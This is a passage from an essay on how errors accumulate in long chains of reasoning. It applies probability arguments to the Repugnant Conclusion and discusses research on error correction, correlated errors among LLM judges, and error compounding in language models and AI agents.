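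A short chain can therefore compel someone to accept a conclusion when a long one can't. Someone who is 90% sure that the Repugnant Conclusion is false must doubt each of ninety comparisons by an average of only 1%, but each of Huemer's two by an average of 45%. If she also doubts transitivity, the average across the three premises is 30%. She can still reject the short chain's conclusion, but only if she was much less sure of its premises than most people say they are.

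*Confidence in the premises of the Repugnant Conclusion* reports an informal survey on premises very like Huemer's. Median confidence among 14 people was 85.5% in the premise about adding people, 90% in the one about equality and 98% in transitivity. Anyone with those three levels of confidence would have to be at least 73.5% sure of the conclusion to be consistent. Six people also rated the conclusion, with a median of 27.5%.

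Medians like these can come from people who are each consistent. Suppose three people each reject a different premise and are certain of the other two. The median for every premise is then 100%, while all three can consistently give the conclusion 0%. Averages are a safer test of consistency. The average answers to the survey were 71.6%, 76.6% and 87%. If the same people had answered every question, consistency would require an average of at least 35.2% for the conclusion. The actual average was 37.5%, so the survey, though its sample is tiny, gives no sign that people in general are being inconsistent.

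### When one premise replaces the ninety

The last row of the table gives the short form of the argument, in which a single principle covers every step from A to Z. If the judge is 99% sure of the principle, she must be at least 99% sure that Z is better than A. If she is 90% sure that Z isn't better, she can't be more than 10% sure of the principle.

Someone who gives up the principle can still be 99% sure of each step if she has other reasons for it, as a court would after hearing ninety disputes. In a spectrum argument she has few such reasons, so the later steps are left with little support.

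The short form helps the defender of the conclusion because doubts no longer add up over ninety steps. But one counterexample is now enough to refute the whole argument, and the endpoint verdict may provide it. Suppose such verdicts are right 80% of the time, whether the true answer is "better" or "not better", and that Z isn't better if the principle is false. If the judge was 99% sure of the principle before judging that Z isn't better, she should still be 96% sure of it afterward. If she was only 70% sure, she should drop to 37%.

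So the source of the 99% matters a great deal. If it came from checking the first few comparisons, it provides little evidence about whether the principle holds at the other end of the chain.

### One long argument or many

In *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described two ways of dealing with arguments like these. In *sequence thinking*, we break a question into parts, take our best guess about each and accept whatever follows. In *cluster thinking*, we look at the question from several perspectives and weigh their conclusions against each other. A perspective can be a detailed model or just a rough comparison, such as noticing that a plan resembles others that went badly (EA Forum, *Sequence vs cluster thinking*).

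Sequence and cluster thinking differ mainly in how much weight they allow one argument to have. A sequence thinker who calculates that one charity does 100,000 times as much good as another will support it even if the calculation is shaky. A cluster thinker limits the weight of any argument she is unsure of, so a shaky argument for a factor of 100,000 counts no more than a shaky argument for a factor of ten. In the case of A and Z, a sequence thinker follows the ninety steps to their conclusion, while a cluster thinker treats them as one consideration and weighs it against the endpoint verdict and perhaps against the poor record of long arguments for startling conclusions.

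The main objection to sequence thinking is that it treats each best guess as settled. Suppose a judge accepts ninety steps because each is 99% likely to be right. If the errors are independent, the chain probably contains a mistake. A single bad guess can also lead her to any conclusion, since nothing outside the chain counts against the result.

Cluster thinking has the opposite fault. It limits the weight of any one argument, but if a short argument is valid and its premises are nearly certain, its conclusion must be nearly certain too. Someone who is 99% sure of each of Huemer's comparisons and certain of transitivity can't lower her confidence in the conclusion to 60% just because it rests on one argument. She has to say which premise she now doubts. Karnofsky sees a related weakness in how people learn. He thinks people who rely on cluster thinking often have sensible views about subjects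 they hardly know, but improve less with study than people who rely on sequence thinking, who ask naive questions at first and eventually understand more.

Huemer is partly a cluster thinker himself, since he uses four arguments and an account of our biases. But he refuses to let one strong reaction outweigh all of them.

### The length this view allows

How long a chain can be depends on how reliable the endpoint verdict is. Suppose the errors in the chain are independent, any error makes its conclusion false, and the endpoint verdict is right with probability v whichever answer is true. If the chain and the verdict disagree, the conclusion is more likely true than false when

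p^n / (1 − p^n) > v / (1 − v)

This is the same as p^n > v, so the judge should follow the chain if it is more reliable than the verdict. By the product rule, the longest tolerated chain is the largest n for which p^n stays above v.

| Reliability of the endpoint verdict | Longest chain that outweighs it, at 99% per step | At 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 68 | 692 |
| 60% | 50 | 510 |
| 80% | 22 | 223 |
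| 90% | 10 | 105 |
| 95% | 5 | 51 |

The first row is the best case for Huemer and Norcross's attack on endpoint verdicts, since it assumes the verdict is right only half the time, no better than a coin toss. Even then, ninety steps that are each 99% reliable are too many to overturn the verdict. To reach Z, the judge needs more reliable steps, a principle that covers them all, or a shorter route.

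Huemer's argument is a shorter chain, with only two comparisons. If each is 99% reliable, together they outweigh any verdict on the last case that is less than 98% reliable, but if each is only 80% reliable, that threshold falls to 64%.

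## The view that errors can be caught on the way

By the product rule, the judge had a 40% chance of reaching Z without a mistake, but that calculation doesn't allow for correcting mistakes along the way. People seldom expect to get a long piece of work right at the first attempt, so they check it as they go. Hume's merchants took precautions with their accounts, and a builder measures the walls before ordering the roof. If someone finds most of the errors in a chain before later steps depend on them, the chain can be much longer for the same risk.

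### What a check is worth

Suppose a second person looks at each step before the judge goes on. He notices 90% of her errors, and she corrects every error he notices. Only a tenth of the original errors survive, so the error rate drops from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance that all ninety steps are right rises to 0.999^90, or 91%. (She could do the checking herself, as some language models do when they recover from their own earlier mistakes, but she may well overlook the same thing twice.)

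The checker will also object to some steps that are right. If he does this 5% of the time, he will raise about 4.5 false alarms in ninety steps and only 0.8 true ones. A judge who reversed her verdict at every objection would end up wrong at 5% of the steps, and her chance of a faultless chain would fall below 1%. Reversing would help only if his false alarm rate were under about 0.9%. If she instead abandoned the chain at the first objection, she would reach Z without a mistake 0.4% of the time. So she has to recheck each step he objects to, and most of that time will go to steps that were right.

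Several judges can also vote on each step. With five independent judges, each right 99% of the time, the majority is wrong only if at least three err on the same step. That happens at about one step in 100,000, so the chance that all ninety steps are right is 99.9%.

Now suppose that all five judges share a tenth of their errors, perhaps because they learned the same false principle. All five are then wrong at one step in a thousand, and their vote is unanimous. The chance of a faultless chain falls back to 91%. Five hundred judges would do no better, because more votes remove only the errors that the judges don't share.

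### A million steps without a mistake

With the help of voting, a language model has completed a task of more than a million steps. The task was the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed. Only one disk can be moved at a time, and a larger disk can never go on a smaller one. With twenty disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. In earlier experiments, models could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero as more were added. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, for one move at a time. Each request contained the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position. The model answered with the next move and the new position, which were then used in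 the next request. Their system, MAKER, solved the twenty-disk puzzle without an error.

For each move, MAKER collected answers until one led every other by three votes. If a single answer is right with probability p, and there is only one wrong alternative, an answer with a lead of k votes is right with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

If each vote has probability p of being right, increasing the lead by one vote multiplies the odds of a right answer by p/(1 − p). For a judge who is right 99% of the time, that factor is 99, so a lead of three gives odds of 99^3 to 1, or about 970,000 to 1, which is ample for ninety steps. Over the million moves of the puzzle, a lead of three would give only a 34% chance of a perfect run, and a lead of four would give 99%. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. GPT-4.1-mini's error rate was closer to one in a thousand,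 so a lead of three was enough.

All the votes came from the same model, but most of its errors were probably random slips. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 sampled moves, it never went wrong on the same move both times. MAKER also discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, since both tended to be signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. This reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. One move still needed 18 votes, for no apparent reason.

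That one move shows a limit of voting, which helps only where the right answer is more likely than any wrong one. If the model had given the right answer for some move only 40% of the time, and the same wrong answer otherwise, a three-vote lead would have gone to the right answer just 23% of the time. The strategy in the prompt made such moves unlikely, because it specified what to do in every position. Meyerson and colleagues point out that the run tested whether models can carry out a plan, not whether they can come up with one. Similarly, if someone gives our judge the principle that ten times as many people make up for a 5% loss, voting can ensure that she applies it correctly ninety times, but it gives no evidence that the principle is true.

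### Checking each step against sound premises

An earlier mistake can mislead the checker too. If one step is false and the next follows from it, someone reading the whole chain may approve the later step because the reasoning is valid. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called ARES that is designed to prevent this. ARES gives each claim a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly the earlier claims support it. The lower an earlier claim's own score, the less often ARES uses it as a premise.

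Suppose the claim in the dog story that the neighbour would agree to the operation scores 0.7. ARES would draw many random samples of the premises and include that claim in about 70% of them. If the next claim, that you may spend her money, scores 0.95 when the sample includes her agreement and 0.1 when it doesn't, its overall score is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.1, or about 0.70. A checker who took her agreement for granted would have given it 0.95.

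To test this, You and colleagues built chains out of arbitrary rules and then removed a rule, so that one step lost its support and the steps after it inherited the fault. In one example, a step used a rule that didn't exist, and the next step applied a genuine rule to the result. A language model that judged the whole chain at once rejected the bad step but gave the next one full marks. ARES gave both of them zero. On chains of up to fifty steps, ARES kept an F1 score of at least 89%, while the other methods fell to between 30% and 40%. (F1 is a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms.)

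On more natural reasoning chains, the advantage almost disappeared. ARES scored 64.0% on one set, against 64.3% for a model judging the whole chain, and 70.8% on another, against 69.9% for a method that trusts all the earlier claims. You et al. explain that these chains contain few inherited errors and that annotators didn't always mark them. ARES's score on the second set dropped to about 50% when a weaker model estimated the support.

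ARES has a narrow statistical guarantee. For a ten-step chain, 265 samples per step are enough to make it 90% likely that every score is within 0.1 of its exact value, and by the same formula 375 would be enough for ninety steps. The exact value is the score the underlying model would give after considering every combination of premises. If that model is wrong about which claims support which, more samples only reproduce its mistake more precisely, and You and colleagues warn that this could create false confidence. Finding a doubtful step also doesn't repair it. If each claim scores 0.99 when the one before it counts as a premise, and 0 otherwise, the ninetieth scores 0.99^90, or about 40%, the same as under the product rule.

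### Keeping intermediate results

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a procedure in which a model retries each step that a check rejects. The model keeps the first proposal that passes, and the chain stops if a fixed number of attempts all fail. The paper shows that allowing more attempts makes the chain less likely to stop but doesn't make the accepted steps more accurate. As long as the model and the check stay the same, a proposal that passes at the fifth attempt is as likely to be wrong as one that passes at the first.

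The important quantity is therefore α, the share of accepted steps that are wrong. With a limited number of attempts at each step, α must be below 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/N) to guarantee a chance of at least 1 − δ that all N steps are right. For ninety steps and a 90% chance, this limit is about 0.117%.

The checker who catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct steps only just meets this standard. About 0.106% of the steps he accepts are wrong. If the judge allows herself three attempts at each step, her chance of reaching Z without a mistake is 89%. With four it is 91%, and more attempts cannot raise it above that. She needs only about 96 attempts on average for the ninety steps.

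A stricter check can lower α, but it may also reject more of the right steps. Liu and colleagues compare two ways of combining several independent checks. If every check has to approve a step, right steps pass less often as chains get longer and need more checks, and the total work can grow much faster than the length of the chain. Requiring only a majority to approve avoids this, provided that the checks approve right steps more often than not.

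The analysis assumes that each new attempt is independent of the failed ones. That is reasonable for a model that samples its answers at random. But a person who goes back to a moral comparison usually remembers her reasons and gives the same answer, so a false alarm could stop her for good.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't test the guarantee for long chains, but the results do show that retries help much more on some problems than on others. One small model solved 8% of three-digit additions in base 7 at the first attempt and 98% within 32 attempts. It solved no base-7 multiplications with seven or more digits in 32 attempts. These figures count a problem as solved if any attempt is right, so someone with the answer key has to pick out the right one.

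Liu and colleagues also warn that checking an answer doesn't check the reasoning behind it. This matters in law because later courts follow the reasoning behind a ruling, which can be bad even when the ruling is right and everyone accepts it.

### Judges who share their errors

A program can verify a move in the Towers of Hanoi, but nobody has a known correct answer against which to check the 57th moral comparison in a chain from A to Z. The easiest check is to ask other judges, which is less useful the more errors they share.

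Language models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied over 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Models also shared errors on legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where those that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4%.

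We can express this loss as a number of independent judges. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine models that had to say whether one sentence follows from another. By this formula the nine are worth about 2.2 independent judges, and no number of similar models would be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item in a thousand. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was right only 91% of the time.

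Stronger models don't solve the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of which of two responses was better. They were right 91% to 93% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Suppose three moral judges were each right 99% of the time and their errors had the same correlation. Whenever one was wrong, each of the others would be wrong about 56% of the time. The majority would then be wrong at 0.56% of the steps or more. Even if errors at different steps were independent, the majority would have at most a 60% chance of getting all ninety steps right.

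Correlated errors are hard to avoid by choosing different judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that mixing model families isn't enough to make errors independent if all the models receive the same prompt, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds correlated errors even between two different kinds of automated judge. Mixing strong and weak models helped more in the study by Hossain and colleagues. Six strong models were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five weaker ones raised that to 3.8.

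Each of these studies had reference answers, so the researchers could tell agreement from accuracy. That is much harder in ethics. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, gave 500 short moral cases to people and models. Pairs of leading models reached the same verdict 91% of the time, and pairs of people 88%. The gap was wider when they were asked which principles made an act wrong. On a scale from 0 to 1, two models' answers overlapped by 0.69, two people's by 0.42, and a model's and a person's by 0.35. The models may all have identified the right reasons, or they may have picked up the same habits from the same texts. Machidon and colleagues can't tell which, because they treat the majority view among their annotators as a point of comparison and not as moral truth.

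Some ways of combining moral judgments could make a shared bias harder to spot. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) pools the judgments of several models and tries to stop a single outlier from distorting the consensus. This is sensible if the outlier is unreliable, but if the other models share a mistake, the outlier may be the only one that is right.

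Objections also may not improve moral judgments. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) reports that models give way on moral questions about as readily when pushed towards a wrong answer as towards a right one, though they were more discriminating on factual questions. A judge that gives way so indiscriminately gains little from a checker who raises five false alarms for every true one.

### Checks that need no answer key

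A judge without an answer key can still look for conflicts between her chain and something outside it.

One way to catch an error is to approach the same case by a different route. For the dog story, you could start from a burst pipe. If a passer-by pays a plumber to stop your empty house from flooding, most people would say you should pay her back. The dog's operation is similar, since someone paid to prevent a loss you couldn't prevent yourself. This route leads to the £900 debt without relying on what a promise to look after a dog includes. If the two routes led to different answers, at least one would contain an error.

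When two routes reach the same answer, how much their agreement supports it depends on what they have in common. Suppose each route gives the right yes-or-no answer 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, an answer on which they agree is 84% likely to be right. If half of each route's errors come from an assumption that both make, that falls to 77%. Both routes to the debt assume that people can owe money for help they never asked for, which is what someone who rejects the conclusion would deny. Huemer's four arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion face the same problem. A second route can expose a slip or a mistaken principle in only one of the routes, but not a mistake that both share.

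Working backwards from the endpoint can find errors of a different kind. Suppose the judge thinks that population 1 is better than A but Z isn't. She can compare population 45 with A directly. If it seems better, she tries one about halfway between 45 and Z, and if not, one about halfway between 1 and 45. If she keeps halving the range this way, within seven comparisons she will find two neighbouring populations, only one of which seems better than A. This can reveal a principle that works near A but fails further out.

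But the search for the faulty step relies on direct verdicts about enormous populations. If each verdict is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that seven are all right is 21%. If Huemer is right that our reactions to large numbers are biased, the search will lead to a sound step, and the judge may have to revise a verdict instead, as in reflective equilibrium. If it is vague which populations are better than A, there may be no exact point where they stop being better.

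The strongest check is to test the chain partway along against a new settled case. A court that has extended a precedent ten times can look for a dispute close to its latest ruling that everyone would decide the same way. If the court's rule gives the wrong result there, at least one of the ten steps went wrong, even if every judge approved them all. Unlike a vote, this test can expose an error that all the judges share, because their agreement on the settled case doesn't come from the chain. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that automated judges share.

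Settled cases can't reveal a mistake that nearly everyone makes, and people have agreed on terrible things. Settled cases also cover only the early steps from A to Z, so checking against them will miss an error that first appears later.

### The length this view allows

If checks miss a share m of a judge's errors, and she corrects the rest, the chance that all her steps are right stays above s as long as

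n < ln(s) / ln(1 − m(1 − p))

| Share of errors missed, at 99% per step | Longest chain above 90% | Longest chain above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 68 |
| 50% | 21 | 138 |
| 25% | 42 | 276 |
| 10% | 105 | 692 |
| 1% | 1,053 | 6,931 |

The judge has to catch only about a quarter of her errors to have a better than even chance of reaching Z without a mistake. For a 90% chance, she has to catch about 88% of them, which she can't do if all her checks share more than about 12% of those errors.

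If she can check her conclusions against settled cases and correct any errors they reveal, the limits in the table apply only to the steps after the last settled case. A court that finds a settled case every ten rulings can extend a precedent ninety times and never be more than ten steps from one. In the sequence from A to Z, if the last settled comparison is at step 10, these checks raise the chance of a faultless chain only from 40% to the 45% worked out above.

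## Whether error rates stay constant along a chain: evidence from machine reasoning

Most of the calculations so far give the judge the same chance of a mistake at every step, whatever happened earlier in the chain. Researchers can check this assumption for a language model doing arithmetic, because they know the correct result after every step, but not for the ninety comparisons between A and Z, where nobody has the right answers. In experiments of this kind, the error rate rises along the chain for some models and stays level for others. Researchers still disagree about whether it ever falls.

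### LeCun's argument

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. In a talk at New York University in March 2023, the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then at Meta, argued that this makes long answers almost certain to go wrong. He reasoned that if each token has a probability e of making the answer incorrect, then by the product rule, with tokens as the steps, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n.

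LeCun acknowledged that the formula assumes errors are independent. According to PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*, his slide included the words "assuming independence of errors", and in a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he called this "a very strong assumption". Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out a second assumption, that the model can't recover from an error. Miranda accepts the algebra and asks whether real systems meet both assumptions.

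The formula also doesn't specify how large e is. If a moral step takes fifty tokens to write out, 99% reliability per step corresponds to about one fatal error per 5,000 tokens.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object that tokens aren't equally risky. They cite evidence that only 5% to 10% of them depend on distant parts of the text. These *key tokens* include factual claims and words that carry the logic. The rest follow from grammar and from what the text has already established, so they get easier to predict as it goes on. If k of the n tokens are key, the formula becomes

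P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

where e_key and e_non are the error rates for key tokens and for the others.

If nine of the ninety steps in the running example are key steps with an error rate of 10% each, and the other 81 carry no risk of error, the judge is still right 99% of the time on average. Her chance of a faultless chain is 39%, almost the same as before. The two formulas diverge for longer chains, because the number of key steps may not grow in proportion to the chain's length. For a chain of 900 steps, the results are as follows.

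| How the number of key steps grows | Key steps in 900 | Chance that all are right |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to length | 90 | 0.008% |
| With the square root of length | 28 | 5% |
| With the logarithm of length | 14 | 23% |
| Not at all | 9 | 39% |

In the dog story, the guess about what the neighbour would agree to is the step most likely to be a key one. Adding routine steps, such as ringing the vet to book the operation, would hardly weaken the conclusion.

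Arbuzov and colleagues ran no experiment of their own. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one set of tasks, so the slower decay they predict is a hypothesis. They give good reasons to doubt LeCun's formula but don't show what should replace it.

### A running sum

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured the decay directly. They wanted a task in which every step was easy and the model didn't have to work out what to do, so that any failure would come from the length of the task. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total that started at zero. It had to give the new total without writing out any reasoning.

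All but the two smallest of the seven models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. By the tolerated-length formula, a constant error rate of 1% would have kept that chance above 50% for 68 turns. A constant rate would have to be at least 4.5% to produce the observed result, which is hard to reconcile with near-perfect first steps.

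Larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones, although the task required no knowledge beyond the list. Sinha and colleagues conclude from this that tests made of short questions can make progress look slower than it is, because tiny gains in per-step reliability allow much longer chains.

They also scored each turn separately, counting it as right if the model added correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy by this measure also fell as the run went on. The likely explanations were that models might do worse as the conversation gets longer, or that their earlier mistakes might lead them to make more.

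To separate the effect of length from that of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Even when every earlier answer was right, accuracy was lower than at the first turn, so length caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as they planted more errors, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. Very large models, with over 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were right, but they too got worse as the planted errors increased.

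### What self-conditioning does to a chain

Self-conditioning can't lower the chance of a chain with no mistakes, because it begins only after the first mistake. Suppose a judge errs at 1% of steps before her first mistake and 5% after it. Her chance of getting all ninety steps right is still 40%, but her average number of mistakes per chain rises from 0.9 to 2.1.

This makes it easy to underestimate her chance of completing a chain without a mistake. Someone who counted all her mistakes over many chains would put her per-step reliability at about 97.6%. The product rule would then give a 12% chance of a faultless chain, less than a third of the true figure. We should count only the steps she takes before her first mistake when estimating that chance.

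The additional mistakes matter when a chain can survive one. The sequence from A to Z can survive a mistaken step if that step is only a slight loss, but each further mistake makes it less likely that all the losses are slight.

What happens after the first mistake also matters if the judge could have corrected it. *ReflectPO* (2026) examined runs by Qwen3-8B, a small model, on tasks that require a series of actions. The model later recovered from only 18.7% of its faulty steps, and it corrected every error in only 14.2% of the runs that contained any. Another language model marked the runs, so these figures also depend on its judgment. If our judge corrected the same share of her mistakes before anything depended on them, her chance of reaching Z with every step right would rise from 40% to 48%. So LeCun's second assumption isn't strictly true even of a small model, but it is close enough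 that the formula still roughly holds.

### Why the rate rises for some models and not for others

Sinha and colleagues attribute self-conditioning to how language models learn. They learn mostly by predicting how a text continues, and the most likely continuation of a text full of wrong totals is another wrong total. The same tendency helps models follow examples of a task in a prompt. Larger models are better at picking up such patterns, which would explain why increasing a model's size doesn't eliminate self-conditioning.

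By contrast, Qwen3 models set to reason before answering were as accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. These models have had further training that rewards them for reaching the right answer, which may weaken the tendency to continue a pattern. They also reason at each turn without access to their reasoning from earlier turns, and the text they produce doesn't refer back to their earlier answers.

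A model can start afresh on this task by adding up the numbers again from zero, because all the earlier words are still in the conversation. For models without this training, removing the earlier turns from view also reduced self-conditioning. Asking them to check their answers or show their working didn't get rid of it.

A slightly different remedy is to tell the model how far it has got. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) studied a long, easy task in which the model had to keep count of something. Once a wrong count appeared in the model's own earlier messages, later counts stayed wrong, but stating the right count corrected them. When the right count came before every message, the study found no counting errors, even under a disruption that otherwise ruined the count. When the right count was stated only once, the correction didn't reliably last. The right count came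 from outside the model, though, and the paper treats supplying it as a separate problem.

Reasoning also allowed much longer chains within a single turn. Sinha and colleagues gave each model many words at once and looked for the largest number of words for which it could get the total right at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 couldn't handle more than six. The table shows how many words some of the leading models of 2025 could handle with reasoning, and the constant error rate that would give the same result.

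| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy | Equivalent error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,940 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |
| The judge in the running example | 22 | 1 in 100 |

At GPT-5's error rate, a chain of ninety steps would be free of errors 99% of the time. This comparison slightly overstates how well the models would do on moral chains. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so a model can add the numbers in groups and combine the results, whereas each step in a moral chain depends on the one before.

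*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) used a task without this shortcut. A model worked through 196 dependent steps of MD5, a procedure that turns a file into a short fingerprint. A wrong digit at any step makes the fingerprint wrong. The paper presents the model's success as evidence against the view that errors must pile up. But the result is equally consistent with the product rule if the error rate per step was very low, which is plausible because the system repeated the arithmetic and compared the results. Even 99% accuracy per step would have given only a 14% chance of getting all 196 steps right.

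### Gradual decay and sudden collapse

If the error rate is constant, success should decline gradually, with each extra step removing the same proportion of the remaining successes. Mittal (2026) tested this prediction on 10,664 runs in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, a single-author preprint from September. Nine models each attempted four kinds of task, ranging from 2 to 32 steps. They kept account balances, tracked a variable's value, applied a series of edits to a short text, or followed a hidden trail by requesting one clue at a time. A program checked every answer.

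Gradual (or geometric) decay in success fitted best for 28 of the 36 model-task pairs. In the other eight, success stayed near perfect up to some length and then collapsed. Mittal tested at most five lengths for each pair, so the curves rest on few points, and most of the models were small or already old in 2026.

The trail of clues is the clearest example of a collapse. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time at two and four steps, 87% of the time at eight, and 13% at sixteen. If the error rate per step had stayed constant, a model that succeeded 87% of the time at eight steps would have succeeded 76% of the time at sixteen.

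Patil, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, report an even sharper drop. They gave seven models chains of simple arithmetic in which each operation used the result of the one before. GPT-4o Mini solved all the problems with up to four steps and none with five or more. A constant error rate could not produce that pattern. The chains included multiplication, so later steps may have been harder because they involved larger numbers, and a fall from 100% to 0% in a single step is abrupt enough to warrant a second test. But a model that seems perfect on short chains could still fail on slightly longer ones.

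Some of Mittal's other results seem to conflict with gradual decay. Accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a long run to 44% in the last third, which Mittal takes as a sign that the risk of error rises along the way. But agents in the study seldom recovered from a mistake, so more of the runs had already gone wrong by the last third. Average accuracy would therefore fall even if the risk of a *first* mistake never changed.

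Mittal also tested whether success falls in longer chains because the conversation becomes too long to follow. That is apparently not the cause, since showing the model less of the history made success fall faster as steps were added. This seems to contradict what Sinha and colleagues found when they removed earlier turns. The two results may be compatible if the history helps when a model needs it to track its progress, but hurts when it mainly contains errors to copy.

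Finally, Mittal forecasts success on longer tasks from an average per-step reliability of 0.61. Raising 0.61 to the eighth power gives 2% for eight steps, but Mittal forecasts 42% for eight steps and 24% for a hundred. No single per-step reliability gives both forecasts. An average over very different models and tasks could, because the few that hardly ever fail would keep the average up on long tasks even when the rest almost always fail. This averaging effect became the main issue in a debate about whether AI agents have a half-life.

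### The half-life debate

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a person. In its first large study, it gave agents 170 tasks, mostly in software, and plotted how often each agent succeeded at tasks of different lengths. In the preprint *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) suggested that the curves arise because an agent runs the same risk of failing for every minute a person would need. Statisticians call the risk of failing at a given moment, for something that hasn't failed yet, the *hazard rate*. If it is constant, an agent's chance of success halves each time the task lengthens by a fixed amount, called the agent's half-life.

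On this model, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent that succeeds half the time on one-day tasks succeeds a quarter of the time on two-day tasks. An agent should succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its half-life, the length at which it succeeds half the time, and 99% of the time on tasks about a seventieth as long. METR found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeds half the time on 59-minute tasks and 80% of the time on 15-minute tasks, which are about a quarter as long, not far from the predicted third. In the running example, the judge's half-life is 69 steps.

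People fit the pattern less well. They succeeded at about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant risk of failure, they would have succeeded at about 6% of twelve-hour tasks, but they succeeded at more than 20%. Ord thought people might be better at correcting their mistakes, or that the curve might combine people of different abilities.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, a blog post of February 2026, he gave up the constant rate. Another researcher had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, in which the probability of success at length t is

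S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the time scale, and k determines how the risk changes as the task goes on. The risk stays constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. Every agent had a k below 1, which persuaded Ord that their risk falls over the course of a task.

To see what is at stake, we can give four judges the same half-life of 69 steps and different values of k.

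| Steps | Risk falls, k = 0.37 | Risk falls, k = 0.6 | Constant, k = 1 | Risk rises, k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 71% | 80% | 90% | 96% |
| 90 | 47% | 44% | 40% | 36% |
| 200 | 36% | 27% | 13% | 3% |

The judge who does best on a single step does worst on a chain of 200 steps. If we don't know k, a test on short chains can lead us to greatly overestimate or underestimate performance on long ones. Ord notes that the Weibull curve and the one METR uses fit the data about equally well, yet their estimates of the longest task an agent can complete with 99% success differ by a factor of twenty.

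### What repeated runs can show

Zhao (2026), in the November preprint *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that such curves can't show whether the risk falls as a task goes on, because the longer tasks are different from the shorter ones, and some tasks are harder per minute than others. Ord had mentioned this in a footnote to his first paper.

Suppose half of a large set of chains are easy, with a constant error rate of 0.1% per step, and half are hard, with a constant rate of 1.9%. The average error rate at the first step is 1%. After ninety steps, 91% of the easy chains but only 18% of the hard ones are still free of errors, so most of the error-free chains are easy and their average error rate is about 0.4% per step. The average has fallen by more than half, though the rate hasn't changed in any chain. The judge in the section on shared errors, whose reliability varied between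 kinds of chain, would show the same apparent improvement.

Zhao proves that if a curve of METR's type seems to show a falling risk, a set of tasks with constant risks can produce exactly the same curve. A set of tasks in which the risk rises can also produce it.

Running the same task twice can help show whether the risk of error changes along a chain. Two runs of 45 steps contain as many steps as one run of 90, but they repeat the first half instead of continuing to the second. If the risk is constant within each chain, the chance that both short runs succeed should equal the chance that the long run does. In the example above, both chances are 55%, even though the chains differ in difficulty. If the risk rises along a chain, both short runs should succeed more often than the long run does, because they avoid the riskier second half. If the risk falls, they should both succeed less often.

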